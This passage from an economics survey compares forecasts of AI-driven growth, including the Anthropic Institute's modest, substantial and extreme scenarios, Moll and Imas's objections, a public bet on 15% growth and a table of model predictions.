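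### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which published it in September 2026. They divide workers into cognitive workers, such as managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, who make up 62% of employment, and everyone else. AI can affect only cognitive workers' tasks, because the model leaves out advances in robotics.

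When AI is useful for a task, it either helps a worker do it or does it alone. Both reduce the cost by the same amount, so both raise productivity by the same amount. But when AI does the task alone, all the worker's earnings from it go to the owners of capital, and someone has to build the capital that does the work. Displaced workers look for jobs in the other group, where AI has made labour relatively scarce. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

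The scenarios share the mid-2026 starting point and differ in what happens by the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving when they do | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that needs no worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
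| Output growth in the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Growth without AI would be 2%, so the modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios and say that today's data can't rule out any of them.

Later surveys of firms and workers should be able to distinguish the three scenarios well before 2030. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. To reach those levels from 1.4% in three and a half years, the share has to double about every 28 months, every 14 months and every nine or ten months, respectively.

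In the extreme scenario, total labour income is within 1% of what it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been, and wages in other jobs are 34% higher. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would compensate the cognitive workers.

Research contributes very little to these results. The economy spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so AI raises research only by making the economy larger, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is 0.6% higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound. They choose the improvements in AI as an input for each scenario, so the model can't show AI research speeding itself up. The 15.4% is therefore the speed of a transition, and growth would need another source once AI had taken over the cognitive work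 it could do.

An AI company has an interest in how people see the effects of AI. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford, according to the author note in a Chinese translation of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The measure of how many tasks AI affects comes from records of how people use Claude. But the paper publishes every equation and gives a source or a stated assumption for every number, and a forecast of 12% unemployment is unlikely to improve people's view of AI. Any influence from the company would matter most in the choice of inputs for 2030, which no data can settle.

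As a comparison, Korinek and colleagues had a polling firm ask 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected AI to be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. For the 3,259 people who answered every question, they ran the answers through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030, very close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results ran from 3% to 10%. Few of these people would have predicted 5.3% growth if someone had simply asked them about GDP. The survey does show that fairly ordinary expectations about AI, put through a standard model, imply a growth rate that the US has rarely reached in recent decades. (The best year of the dot-com boom was 4.7%.)

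### When capital is scarce

Someone has to supply the capital that does the work of people. In the main version of the model, the capital stock rises by 3% for each 1% rise in what owners can charge for its use. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with values other than 3%.

| Rise in capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Output compared with no AI | Average wage | Yearly return to capital |
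|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | 10.3% |
| 3% (main version) | +32% | +10% | 8.3% |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | 7.5% |
| No limit | +43% | +30% | 6.5% |

When capital is scarce, output rises by about a third less, and wages fall instead of rising. Workers lose tasks to machines in every row, but the rows differ in whether there are enough machines to make the remaining workers more valuable.

A worse case for workers combines the substantial scenario's AI progress with scarce capital and the extreme scenario's degree of automation. Output is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but labour income falls by 4.3% of GDP. It would take 84% of the gain to keep cognitive workers' incomes where they would have been.

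Even the top row may be optimistic. The model doesn't track saving, but its figures imply how much investment each scenario needs. Without AI, capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, and the economy invests about 24% of its output to replace what wears out and to grow by 2% a year. In the main version of the extreme scenario, capital ends up 56% higher than it would without AI. By a rough calculation, the US would have to invest about three quarters of its output from mid-2026 to the end of 2029, unless it borrowed part of the money from abroad. The top row would require more than half, and the substantial scenario about 37%.

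Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their value of 3% is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They chose it because AI runs mostly on computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two and finance on world markets. That is a fair reason to use a value above the historical one, but it hardly justifies assuming that three quarters of GDP is invested.

They also note that the model has no Euler equation linking growth to the return on saving. With impatience at 2% and η at 2, as before, savers who expected their consumption to grow by 15% a year would want a return of about 32%, rather than 8.3%. The extreme scenario is therefore best read as an estimate of what AI could do to output if financing were hardly an obstacle.

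### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, published in early September, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They hold this view even though they describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening.

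They concede that nothing in growth theory rules out much higher rates. An undergraduate version of the Solow model can produce an explosion with harmless-looking numbers once automation lets capital replace labour. Moll and Imas argue that such models rely on assumptions that all have to hold in practice:

- automation is fast and reaches the whole economy
- people go on spending heavily on the things that machines make
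- someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively

The second is a version of the weak-link argument, applied to messy jobs that are hard to automate, services that people want a person to provide, and goods that need scarce materials. The third is the demand objection.

Their list usefully shows where a forecast can fail, but not every item is necessary. If automation is complete and cheap, explosive research isn't needed, because an economy whose machines can build more machines can grow by 30% a year without any improvement in technology. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches 15% with AI doing less than a third of workers' tasks and research contributing almost nothing, though it does need a great deal of capital. The cyber condition is also weaker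 than the others. To bring growth down from 15% to below 10%, attacks would have to destroy or prevent about 5% of GDP, and then do so on a larger scale every year.

A burst of automation can produce a single year of 15% growth, but sustaining that rate for ten years would require nearly everything on the list.

#### Thinking in levels

Moll and Imas also recommend guessing how much richer people will be in 15 years and working out the growth rate from that, rather than guessing the growth rate directly. Becoming twice as rich in that time, which sounds like a lot, takes growth of 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today.

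This exercise is a good check on careless use of large percentages. China's growth of around 10% a year multiplies output by about four over 15 years, so a tenfold rise in that time would go far beyond any precedent. But the exercise relies on intuition about something nobody has experienced, and intuitions about how rich people will be in 2041 come from living with 2% growth. It shows that double-digit growth would be astonishing, and its proponents would agree.

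The average also doesn't show when the growth happens. Moll and Imas point out that if growth is slow at first, it has to be faster later to reach the same level. If output per person doubles in 15 years but grows by only 2% a year for the first ten, it has to grow by more than 10% a year for the last five. Someone could accept their baseline as an average and still expect double-digit growth by the end of the period.

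### A bet on 15%

Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which he and four others agreed in mid-August on the social network X. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because growth is measured from the previous peak. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

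The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho put up $100,000 against each of them. At these four-to-one odds, each bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen presumably think the chance is higher, and Moll and Ho think it is lower.

The 20% break-even chance may understate how likely the fast-growth side thinks fast growth is. The stakes are adjusted for inflation but not for income, so that side would collect when everyone was richer and an extra dollar mattered less. If its members were 30% richer than otherwise, and doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, the break-even chance would rise to about 30%. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity, so this matters less for him.

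The agreement contains the terms of the bet but no arguments for either side. Erdil and Besiroglu make the general case for fast growth. They argue that AI labour can expand quickly, that it restores increasing returns to scale, and that automating many tasks within a short time raises output sharply while the automation lasts. The last argument is the most relevant to the bet, because one year of fast enough growth is enough to win. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, output per person would grow by about 16% in the year to the start of 2030 (the paper reports log growth, which is slightly lower), and MacAskill and his partners would win with almost four years to spare. If AI spread somewhat more slowly, or capital were somewhat scarcer, growth would be too slow for them to win.

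A November account differs from these terms. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports the economist Arnold Kling's description, in which Moll stands to lose $80,000, Dwarkesh Patel has joined MacAskill, and Robin Hanson supports the other side. Hanson's support would not necessarily contradict his 2001 model, in which growth jumps to 45% once machines can do people's work, because the model gives no date for when they can.

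### Forecasts from inside and outside the industry

People who work in AI often expect much faster growth than economists do. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI could push growth to roughly 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas take the phrase to mean growth of 100% a year, but it could also mean two or three doublings over the decade, which would require growth of 15% or 23% a year.

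These are opinions, with no published calculation to check. Amodei's range has some support from his company's own model, but only in the scenario the model's creators call extreme.

Cunningham (2025) collected numerical forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. In 2023, Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, and Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek predicted 2.8 points. A scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI comes to do all human work, gives growth of about 18% a year. Korinek also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's paper, whose scenarios range from 2.4% to 15.4%, so the growth rates in his work vary widely with the assumptions about AI.

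Nearer-term forecasts are lower. The economist Gad Levanon expects US growth to average 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calibrates a model to the amount that companies are investing in AI and finds expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk around it. This is higher than anything in the bond market suggests. Any mistakes investors are making also affect the estimate, so 7% is too high if companies are building too many data centres.

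Discussion doesn't seem to bring technologists and economists closer. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that they remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. The models make this plausible because the modest and extreme scenarios both fit the data for 2026, so a person's view of the next few years has to come mostly from elsewhere. An economist who starts from 150 years of 2% growth and an engineer who starts from the last three years of AI progress can look at the same evidence and both keep their views.

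### The same automation, different growth

Three of the forecasts assume about the same amount of automation. Aghion and Bunel assume AI takes over 30% of tasks, and the extreme scenario assumes people use AI for 30% of workers' tasks. In GATE, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, whereas Aghion and Bunel forecast a gain of less than 1 percentage point a year.

Larger cost savings explain part of this, roughly doubling the productivity gain from 6.8% in Aghion and Bunel's calculation to 13.4% in the extreme scenario. Investment matters more, since the capital that the scenario assumes raises the output gain to 32%. Timing explains the rest, because Aghion and Bunel spread their gain evenly over ten years, whereas most of the gain in the extreme scenario comes in the last two. In GATE, the planner's enormous early spending on chips has a similar effect.

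The table lists these forecasts alongside others from earlier sections. Models with more loops generally predict faster growth for the same automation, but the pace of automation matters at least as much, as the two simulations by Jones and Tonetti show.

| Model | Automation assumed | Loops included | Growth predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks over ten years | None | Under 0.1 points a year added to productivity growth |
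| Aghion and Bunel | 30% of tasks over ten years | None | 0.7 points a year added to productivity growth |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI used for 4% of workers' tasks by 2030 | Investment; research only through a larger budget | 2.4% in the year to 2030 |
| Same, substantial | 12% by 2030 | Same | 5.4% |
| Same, extreme | 30% by 2030 | Same | 15.4% |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Machines improve at their past pace | Investment, research and further automation | 2.5% per person by 2075 |
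| Same, fast | Machines improve as fast as in the computer industry | Same | Nearly 10% per person by 2040 |
| GATE | 30% of tasks, then 50–70% | Investment in chips; research through a larger budget | Over 20%, then over 30% |
| Davidson and colleagues | More than 13% of tasks in research and production | Investment; software, chip and general research | A growth rate that keeps rising |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, machine workers at $15,000 | All tasks | Investment | About 30% if the economy invests a fifth of its output |
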